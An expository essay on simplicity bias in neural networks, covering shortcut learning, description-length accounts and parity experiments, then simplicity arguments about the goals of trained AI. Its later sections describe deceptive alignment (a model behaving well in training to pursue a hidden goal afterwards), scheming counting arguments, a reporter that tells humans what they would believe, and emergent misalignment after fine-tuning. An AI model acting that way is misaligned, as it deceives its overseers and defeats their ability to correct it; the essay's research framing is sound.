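If two rules fit the data and one is much simpler, networks trained from different seeds should agree more often, because each network is much more likely to learn the simpler rule. But they may all learn the wrong rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier can use colour or shape, and colour is the simpler cue. If the training set contains no polar bears, both cues predict every label correctly, but a classifier that relies on colour will label a polar bear a swan. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the designer cares about.

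### Networks that ignore 49 good cues

Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they controlled the complexity of each cue. They measured a cue's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that cue. In one dataset, every input had 50 coordinates, and each coordinate was enough to predict the label by itself. On the first coordinate, one class had only negative values and the other only positive ones, so a single threshold separated them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

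To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers replaced chosen coordinates with values drawn at random from other examples, which broke their link with the label. They measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Scrambling the first coordinate reduced this measure to 0.5 and scrambling the other 49 left it at 1.0, so the networks had ignored 49 perfectly reliable cues. The result was the same when the simplest cue had five bands and the others had seven, so the effect isn't limited to cues with a single threshold.

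Images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck. In training, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so they would treat a 0 with a truck as a 0 with a car, probably with high confidence.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue less reliable. For 10% of the examples, the first coordinate took a random value near zero, so this cue alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the other 49 coordinates could give 100%. The networks still relied only on the first coordinate. Their preference for the simple cue lowered their accuracy even on new data from the same source.

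This result does not contradict the theorem that gradient descent finds the widest margin, because the theorem covers linear classifiers and a boundary that uses the banded coordinates has to bend. A boundary that used all 50 coordinates would lie farther from the training points than one that used only the first. The networks instead learned a straight boundary close to the data, so small changes to an input could change the predicted label.

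These datasets are artificial, and the researchers could only conjecture that the same thing happens more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic data because separate features are hard to define in real data. It proposes a more general definition, under which a function is simple if it depends only on a few weighted sums of the inputs, and reports the bias in networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) reports harm even without an obvious shortcut. The bias widened the gap in accuracy between groups of examples when one group was more complex for the model than the other, even if both were equally common in the training data.

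### When a complex cue is worth its cost

The results so far do not tell us when a network will move on to a more complex cue. Marty and colleagues propose an answer based on minimum description length. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of h bits to record for each label, the total length for N training examples is

L + N · h

A complex cue c has a shorter total than a simple cue s when the saving on the labels exceeds the extra cost of describing c:

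N · (h_s − h_c) > L_c − L_s

Suppose a bird classifier can use the colour of the background, which takes 100 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, leaving 0.81 bits per label to be specified. The shape of the bird takes 2,000 bits to describe and is always right, so it leaves none. The classifier could also memorise the labels, at one bit each. These numbers are illustrative.

| Training examples | Memorising: total bits | Colour: total bits | Shape: total bits |
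|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 181 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 911 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,213 | 2,000 |

Memorising takes the fewest bits up to about 530 examples, then colour does, and from about 2,340 examples shape does. More data help here because the bits needed to correct the shortcut's errors grow with the number of examples. If colour were also right every time, h_s and h_c would both be zero, and shape would take 1,900 more bits than colour however much data there were. This matches the networks that ignored 49 equally reliable cues.

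More data can also hurt. Suppose 15% of the labels do not match the shape, so shape leaves 0.61 bits per label. Each photograph also carries a mark that identifies the camera, and in the training set the camera and the background together predict every label, including those that do not match the shape. Learning all the marks takes 8,000 bits. Shape gives the shorter total up to about 9,800 examples, and the camera marks give the shorter total beyond that. A classifier trained on 50,000 photographs would fail on pictures from a new camera, while one trained on 5,000 would still use shape.

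Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is at least 5. Each picture also had a colour and a pattern of 32 black and white pixels along its right edge. The pictures came from two sources with opposite links between colour and label. In the first test, three quarters of the pictures came from one source, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always predicted it correctly. In the second test, the sources were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels. But the edge pattern revealed the source, and together with the colour it gave the label exactly. Using the edge pattern meant memorising 50 arbitrary patterns for each source.

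Small networks with two hidden layers behaved as the account predicts. In the first test, they relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large. In the second, they relied on the digit most at an intermediate size, then on the patterns as the training set grew. Across many versions of the tasks, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to the digit at a smaller size when colour was less reliable, and kept using it up to a larger size when there were more patterns to memorise. However, the switch was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one.

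The method for measuring description length calls for some caution, because it depends on the networks themselves. The researchers trained networks on data in which only one cue carried information, and added up the extra bits needed to record new labels before the networks had fully learned the cue. By this measure, a cue is simple if such a network learns it from few examples, which comes close to defining "simple" as "easy for this network". The test is still informative, because measurements on separate cues predicted what networks would do when all the cues were present. But it doesn't show that the networks prefer short descriptions in any language defined independently of them.

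The account has more trouble explaining the unreliable cue in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Given that cue, each label still takes about 0.1 bits to encode, so after 10,000 examples the networks should switch to a banded coordinate whose description is 1,000 bits longer, but they did not. Perhaps the bands take more bits than this to describe, or the training sets were too small. Or training may not always end at the shortest description, as Lan, Chemla and Katzir found for formal languages.

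### Parity and noise

The odd-or-even rule, also called parity, outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. It is useful for testing these ideas because researchers can adjust its difficulty precisely. In a sparse parity task, only some of the input bits affect the output, and the learner has to find out which.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with plain layered networks on parities of about half the input bits. Both learned the rule for 16 bits from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, and made no errors on new inputs. A function that memorised the training labels would have fitted them equally well, so a preference for short rules clearly succeeds here. A preference for low sensitivity probably does not explain the success, because the rule has an average sensitivity of 8, the same as a random function of 16 bits.

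The two kinds of network differed on harder versions. With ten times as many examples, the plain networks learned parities of up to 22 bits. The transformers did better when Paren gave some examples the wrong label, because they were less likely to memorise the errors, but they did worse on long inputs. The comparison is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and the training settings differed.

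Paren also tested competing cues. In one experiment, one cue was a parity of 8 bits that was right 85% of the time, and the other was a parity whose length and reliability varied. Given at least 80,000 examples, both plain networks and transformers learned the better cue in every case, as the compression account would predict. In a harder experiment, five short parities were each right 60% of the time and one long parity was always right. Trained on 8,000 examples, both kinds of network usually failed to use the reliable cue once it had ten or more bits, although they fitted the training set almost perfectly. With fresh examples at every step, the plain networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. When they could not memorise and no simple rule worked, they sometimes learned hardly anything.

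One of Paren's results resembles the case where more data hurt, but the cause was too little training. With training limited to 10,000 steps, a transformer reached 75.7% test accuracy on 18-bit parity from 8,000 examples and only 50.1% from 80,000. Its accuracy on the 80,000 training examples was also about 50%, so it had not yet learned to fit them and had not moved to a more complex cue. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100%.

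Noise in the inputs can make the wrong function the best one to learn. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, but each recorded bit is wrong with probability 25%. If the recorded bits are 111, the chance that all three true bits are 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best guess is therefore 0 even for 111, so "always 0" is the most accurate function on the noisy data. It is also simpler than the true rule, but it gives the wrong answer for 111 when the inputs are clean.

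Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, studied this situation by training transformers and LSTMs on inputs with randomly flipped bits but the original labels, then testing them on clean inputs. On majority votes among three or five relevant bits, the typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise levels. But parity and odd-sized majorities are special, because the same rule is best for both noisy and clean inputs.

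The researchers then generated 3,200 random functions that depend on five to eight of the input bits. The best rule for noisy inputs was usually much less sensitive than the true function, and never more sensitive. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but typically failed on clean ones. These failures are not clear evidence against the simplicity bias, since the wrong function fitted the noisy data better.

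Peters and colleagues separated the two explanations in a more controlled experiment. They chose a function with a much less sensitive rival that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs. The transformers converged on the rival. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, the transformers learned the true function, but only for a narrow range of settings. The LSTMs also failed, but they did so because they memorised the training examples. This is good evidence that a preference for insensitive functions can by itself lead a transformer to the wrong answer. However, the noise was heavy, and random bit flips may be a poor model of errors in text.

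### Activation functions made for the task

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested how well the usual preference for simple functions suits real tasks. Their earlier work had shown that a network's activation function strongly affects how complex the functions it computes tend to be. Instead of choosing a standard curve such as ReLU, they learned a curve for each task, made of straight segments between about 50 points with adjustable heights. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve would also work in later training runs.

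| Tasks | Result with learned activation functions |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (four datasets) | Little or no gain over ReLU |
| The same images, predicting the class as a number | Clear gain |
| 16 real datasets in table form | Closed the gap between ReLU networks and decision trees |
| Addition modulo 27 | Learned about ten times faster |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, one shared curve | Average score of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU |

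The last score combines two measures, speed on the tasks that ReLU networks can solve and accuracy on the tasks they cannot.

For image classification, the outer loop started from ReLU and arrived at a curve very similar to GELU, which engineers already used, so the usual bias seems close to the best available for these tasks. Teney and colleagues suggest that in tabular data, small changes in the input often have abrupt effects. For example, sales may change sharply between Saturday and Sunday, whereas a small change to a photograph rarely changes its label. Decision trees split the data at sharp thresholds, and the networks with learned curves developed similar boundaries. Even so, the most accurate functions were simple on some of the 16 datasets and complex on others.

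Complexity is probably only part of the explanation. On one image dataset, networks with learned curves and networks with ReLU differed in accuracy even when their functions were equally complex. For modular addition, the learned curves looked like sine waves, which suit a task where the answer repeats at regular intervals. These curves may have helped by giving the network a better description language, much as the sine and cosine inputs did in Aguilar and colleagues' extrapolation experiments.

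Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten classes of collages, each combining an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but it still did worse than a network trained on photographs alone. After enough training steps, the network again relied mainly on the digit. To find this activation function, the researchers needed held-out collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to specify which cue they wanted the network to use.

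Most of these networks were small. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* examines CLIP models already trained on a large collection of captioned images. The researchers strengthened or weakened the models' simplicity bias by changing the activation functions or the scale of internal signals, and measured it by comparing the models' responses to coarse and fine detail. They then trained the models further on specific tasks.

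A stronger bias usually helped on new kinds of image. It raised the average accuracy of the model ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and two later versions of that test from 90.7% to 92.1%. But on photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, another model, ViT-B/16, did best overall with a slightly weaker bias than its original one. A weaker bias also mostly helped on adversarial inputs. Under one standard attack, strengthening the bias reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6%.

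Shah and colleagues suggested that an extreme simplicity bias could explain both poor performance on shifted data and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. The CLIP results fit this explanation better for adversarial inputs than for shifted data. However, the shifted images in these tests were mostly ordinary pictures from new sources, and were not chosen to separate a shortcut from the cue the designer wanted.

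### Adding information about the task

Designers have several ways to keep a network from relying on a shortcut. The three-bit example, in which "x1" and "x2" fit the training data equally well, shows what information each method adds.

One approach is to keep several hypotheses. In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed training several predictors together to fit the labelled data, with an objective that rewards them for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs from the new situation. Damien Teney and colleagues published a related method, also in 2022, that trains a set of models to depend on the input in different ways. In the three-bit example, one predictor might learn "x1" and the other "x2", and a single label for the input 100 would show which to keep.

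Ordinary ensembles, which combine separately trained networks, lack this advantage. Shah and colleagues found that they can fail to correct the bias, presumably because every member relies on the same simple cue. The unlabelled inputs show which new combinations of features occur, and the extra label shows which predictor is right on them. Simplicity still has a role in proposing the candidates, because disagreement alone does not single out the pair "x1" and "x2". The functions "x1 and x2" and "x1 or x2" also disagree on all four unseen inputs.

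Another approach is to collect more examples in which the cues disagree. In the bird example, suppose background colour and shape disagree in 1% of photographs. Colour then leaves 0.08 bits per label to encode, and shape gives the shorter total description after about 23,500 examples, including about 235 in which the cues disagree. If they disagree in 25% of photographs, about 2,340 examples are enough. A designer who looks for waterbirds on land can therefore get the same result with a much smaller training set, but must first suspect that the background might be a shortcut.

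The third approach is to build a known symmetry into the network or the data. If we know that changing x2 never changes the label, then 100 must have the same label as 110, and 010 must have the same label as 000. The same reasoning determines the labels of 101 and 011, so "x1" is the only one of the 16 consistent functions that remains. For photographs, a designer who knows that colour is irrelevant can convert every picture to greyscale.

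A symmetry can also rule out the simplest functions. If we know that swapping x1 and x2 never changes the label, neither "x1" nor "x2" can be right, because the swap turns 100 into 010, and each rule gives these two inputs different labels. Four functions are left, including "x1 and x2" and "x1 or x2". Choosing the shortest rule would have given "x1" or "x2", which are both wrong.

All three approaches rule out the shortcut by using information about the task rather than a preference for simplicity. The designer may supply a label from the new situation, a suspicion about a particular cue, or knowledge of what does not matter. The simplest function that remains may then be a good choice.

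### Simplicity as a default

Defenders of simplicity can reply that it is a good default when we know little about a task in advance, as is often the case. Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity bias of neural networks is "evidently very effective on average", and say that their results do not contradict this. A general preference for complexity would not be a sensible alternative, because a function can be complex in many ways. Marty and colleagues add that a learner that uses a shortcut is not making a mistake about its training data. If there are too few data for a more complex rule to save more description length than it adds, the shortcut is the better explanation by that standard.

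This seems a good argument against replacing the simplicity bias everywhere. It helps less with competing cues, because both the shortcut and the cue the designer wants may be very simple compared with most functions that fit the training data. A rule based on background colour and one based on a bird's shape are both far simpler than a list of memorised labels. A bias against memorising can therefore work very well on average and still lead the network to use the background instead of the shape.

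The average also depends on which tasks we count. Teney and colleagues point out that engineers settled on today's activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks, which helps explain why these functions suit images. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in forecasting. The designers of the forecasting model Chronos replaced it with Chronos-Bolt, which reads measurements in blocks of 16 and so favours slow changes over fast ones. They had checked this and their other changes on the standard benchmarks. In later tests on chaotic systems, where fast changes carry essential information, the original Chronos forecast more accurately.

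## Simplicity arguments about the goals of trained AI systems

Some networks choose actions instead of labels. People often describe such a system by its goal, the outcome its actions tend to bring about. Several goals can lead to the same actions in training but different ones later, just as "x1" and "x2" agree on every training input in the three-bit example. People therefore ask which of these goals is simplest to predict what the system will do in new situations.

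In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem using the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere after training, the agent often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels corrected most of this.

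"Run to the right" may be the simpler goal, because the agent does not have to recognise a coin. But both goals take only a few words in English, and the experiment did not measure the complexity of either. It shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal that fits its training, but not that the agent learned that goal because it was simple.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe an even harder case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the training objective rewards light. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp and not the button. But training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

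### Simple goals and good behaviour in training

Hubinger and colleagues expect that some unintended goals will usually be simpler than the intended one. Many goals agree with the training objective during training but few agree with it everywhere, so a simple goal is more likely to be found among those that agree only during training. In their example from evolution, humans care about food and pain, which they can perceive directly. To care about spreading their genes instead, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, because they could not learn about it through their senses.

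More varied training should expose a simple unintended goal, as moving the coin did. However, a system might behave well in training because it has a different goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot moves around a grid in five rounds. It is trained to reach corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change this goal after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training replaces its goal with reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

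This strategy requires a goal that extends beyond the current round, knowledge of the training objective, and an expectation that training will eventually stop changing the system. Hubinger and colleagues consider separately whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely.

In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that a preference for simplicity makes deceptive alignment likely. He imagines a capable model as three parts:

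total length = L(world model) + L(planning procedure) + L(goal)

Every model that performs well needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so how simple a model is depends mainly on its goal. One model has the training objective as its goal and must contain a full description of it. Another contains a pointer to the objective, such as "whatever this person says". A deceptive model only needs some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because it can work out while running that good behaviour in training will help it achieve that goal. The description of its goal therefore doesn't get longer as the training objective becomes more complicated.

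Suppose the training objective takes 500 bits to describe and the gold-coin goal takes 30. If a model's probability is proportional to 2^(−length), the deceptive model with the gold-coin goal is 2^470 times as probable as the model that contains the full objective.

Critics of this comparison have pointed out that the deceptive model must also represent the training objective to act on it, so the shared world model already contains a description of that objective. An aligned model can then use a pointer to that description. A 20-bit number can pick out any one of about a million concepts, so if the objective is one of them, a simpler goal can save little more than 20 bits.

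Hubinger thinks the right pointer is hard to specify. He compares the problem to that of a duckling, which follows the first thing it sees, usually but not always its mother. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a capable model would represent the training objective as a single concept. If it would, the remaining gap of 20 bits still means a factor of a million in probability under this prior, but a change of description language could easily reverse it. Hubinger says nobody knows whether the gap is closer to 10 bits or 10,000. If it is 10 bits, he thinks a modest change to training might overcome it.

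A preference for fast computation would work against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning before it acts. Hubinger doubts that designers will want such a preference, since networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to predict badly on new data. This result is the peak in test error seen in the double descent experiments, and it concerns the number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to the amount of computation.

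Hubinger also considers the case where the path of training matters more than the simplicity of the result. He argues that making a model's existing goal long-term is a small change, and that it immediately improves the model's behaviour in training if the model understands how training works. His best guess is that gradient descent favours deception in both cases. These arguments concern hypothetical models, and he acknowledges that researchers poorly understand the inductive biases of networks.

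### Counting goals

Another argument relies on the number of possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains that such arguments start from a space containing many more Xs than Ys and conclude that we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are the many long-term goals that could motivate a system to behave well in training as a means to something else.

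Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed the counting and simplicity arguments separately in a 2023 report on such scheming. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will fail on new data, because most functions that fit a training set are wrong elsewhere. Yet in the seven-bit experiments, trained networks did far better on simple targets than a function picked at random from those that fit the training set would.

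Belrose and Pope also object to treating all goals as equally likely, because the number of goals depends on how we divide them up. "Collect stamps" is one goal, but we could instead list a separate goal for each country's stamps. They also doubt that an AI system has goals separate from its behaviour.

Some critics of the essay agree that treating all possible goals as equally likely is a poor model of training, but still see the variety of possible scheming goals as weak evidence that training will produce a schemer. Others reply that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers spent years finding methods to prevent it, and that nobody has yet found methods that prevent scheming.

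The best reply seems to be to weight each goal by its simplicity. Hubinger does something close to this when he uses counting as a first estimate of how many bits a kind of model needs. If 2^20 (about a million) goals each take 40 bits, each has weight 2^(−40), and their total weight is 2^(−20), the same as that of one 20-bit goal. This weighting avoids the false prediction about overfitting, because functions that memorise labels are numerous but each has a very long description. But it turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument, which requires a description language and evidence that training favours goals with short descriptions in that language.

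### Honest answers and predicted beliefs

Simplicity might also affect whether an AI system accurately reports the information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose forecast looks best. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place. The predictor may contain the information that the theft will happen, so the system has a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

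People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Both the direct translator and the human simulator, as Christiano and colleagues call them, will fit those answers. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. But if a thief tampers with the cameras well enough to fool people, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

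With a large enough predictor, a penalty on complexity could favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which counts against it, but that model has a fixed size, while translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows. Finding the diamond is easy if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, but if it represents only atoms or physical fields, the translator has to build up the concept of a diamond through several layers.

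Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people answer 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no training questions wrongly, in ways that a model of human reasoning predicts. The human simulator reproduces these answers without any extra bits, but the direct translator answers those questions correctly, so it needs a list of exceptions to fit the labels. The list takes about 800 bits, which minimum description length counts against the direct translator.

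Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty on computation. They find it more promising because the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, but they describe cases where it could fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* examine another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

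The researchers consider all these possible failures because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. They do not claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence on real networks in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple linear formulas applied to the models' internal signals, especially in the middle layers, usually still gave the correct answer.

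This suggests that translation can be very simple in existing models. But the researchers had created the errors themselves, on questions whose answers they knew. Christiano and colleagues worry about a predictor whose concepts differ greatly from ours.

### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour may not be enough to identify their goals. Suppose a shopper always buys hard mangoes. She may like hard mangoes and choose well, dislike them and consistently choose badly, or have no preference and buy them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same purchases.

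Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. A policy π gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner represents all of the person's rationality and biases. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which

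p(R) = π

Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. This remains true even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation. The natural remedy is to choose the pair with the shortest description, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are always close to the shortest:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward.
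- The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The first makes the person indifferent to everything, the second perfectly rational and the third perfectly irrational.

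To prove this, start with the shortest pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour. Running p on R produces π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. If those instructions take at most c bits, each absurd pair satisfies

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. No explanation can therefore beat the absurd ones by more than c bits.

By a similar argument, a preference for simpler explanations cannot even distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid. Let −R be the reward function R with its signs reversed, and let −p be the planner that reverses the signs of any reward it receives and then applies p. The two reversals cancel, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Reversing signs takes only a short instruction, so if p and R are a sensible explanation of the person's behavior, the opposite explanation, −p and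 −R, is nearly the same length. An assistant that accepted the opposite explanation would work against everything the person wanted.

The proof assumes a language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is usually longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe many human biases in detail. For example, a full explanation would have to account for an experiment they cite in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

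They conclude that we need assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes, and that observation alone can't supply those assumptions. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

The proof does not depend on the policy being human, so it should apply equally to the behaviour of a trained network. If we know only what the network does, the simplest goal that explains its behaviour may be absurd. Hubinger's argument avoids this problem by assuming that the goal and the planning procedure are separate parts inside the network. Researchers could in principle check this assumption by examining the network, but Hubinger expects real models to be messier than that.

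### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about which behaviours training selects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages, even ones like "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code", and a general one, such as "behave badly", and the model learned something closer to the general rule.

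Simplicity offers an easy explanation of why a model trained to give bad answers about code also gives bad answers on other subjects, since "give bad answers" is shorter than "give bad answers about code and good answers about everything else". But this explanation deserves less credit than it would if more people had used it to predict the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the result was public found it highly unexpected.

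Later work supports part of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is good evidence that training is biased toward the general solution, but neither measure is the length of a goal's description in a language defined independently of the network.

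Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice several times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better on other topics. The largest difference they found shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, as we would expect if it was mostly due to chance. But they tested only one combination of model and dataset this way, and all the runs may have ended at essentially the same solution.

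Other results suggest that the models did not learn a rule as simple as "behave badly". Harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 across questions, with higher scores for less harmful answers. A model's internal signals before fine-tuning could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends partly on what the model already contains.

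Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training without teaching the model a new goal. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on Stack Overflow, one with the most popular answers and the other with the least popular. Fine-tuning on either dataset produced broad misalignment, though the unpopular answers produced more. Learning a general rule of giving bad answers cannot easily explain why the popular answers had this effect, but partly forgetting the safety training could.

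*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment occurs in many models, even when fine-tuning is limited to rank-1 changes, in which every row of the change to a weight matrix is a multiple of the same row. Describing such a change to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A change with a short description can therefore produce broad misbehaviour. To show that training favours broad misbehaviour because it is simpler, researchers would also need to find the shortest description of a change that produces only the narrow behaviour.

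*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also says that the reason for the broad effect "remains contested". Earlier studies found that measured misalignment depends on who or what judges the answers, and that a general loss of ability can look like misalignment. The new benchmark tests eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one, and measures whether the model's answers remain competent and coherent. This should help separate a learned tendency to misbehave from ordinary damage caused by fine-tuning. A test of simplicity would also need a measure of complexity, chosen before training, that applies to both "give bad financial advice" and "give bad advice".
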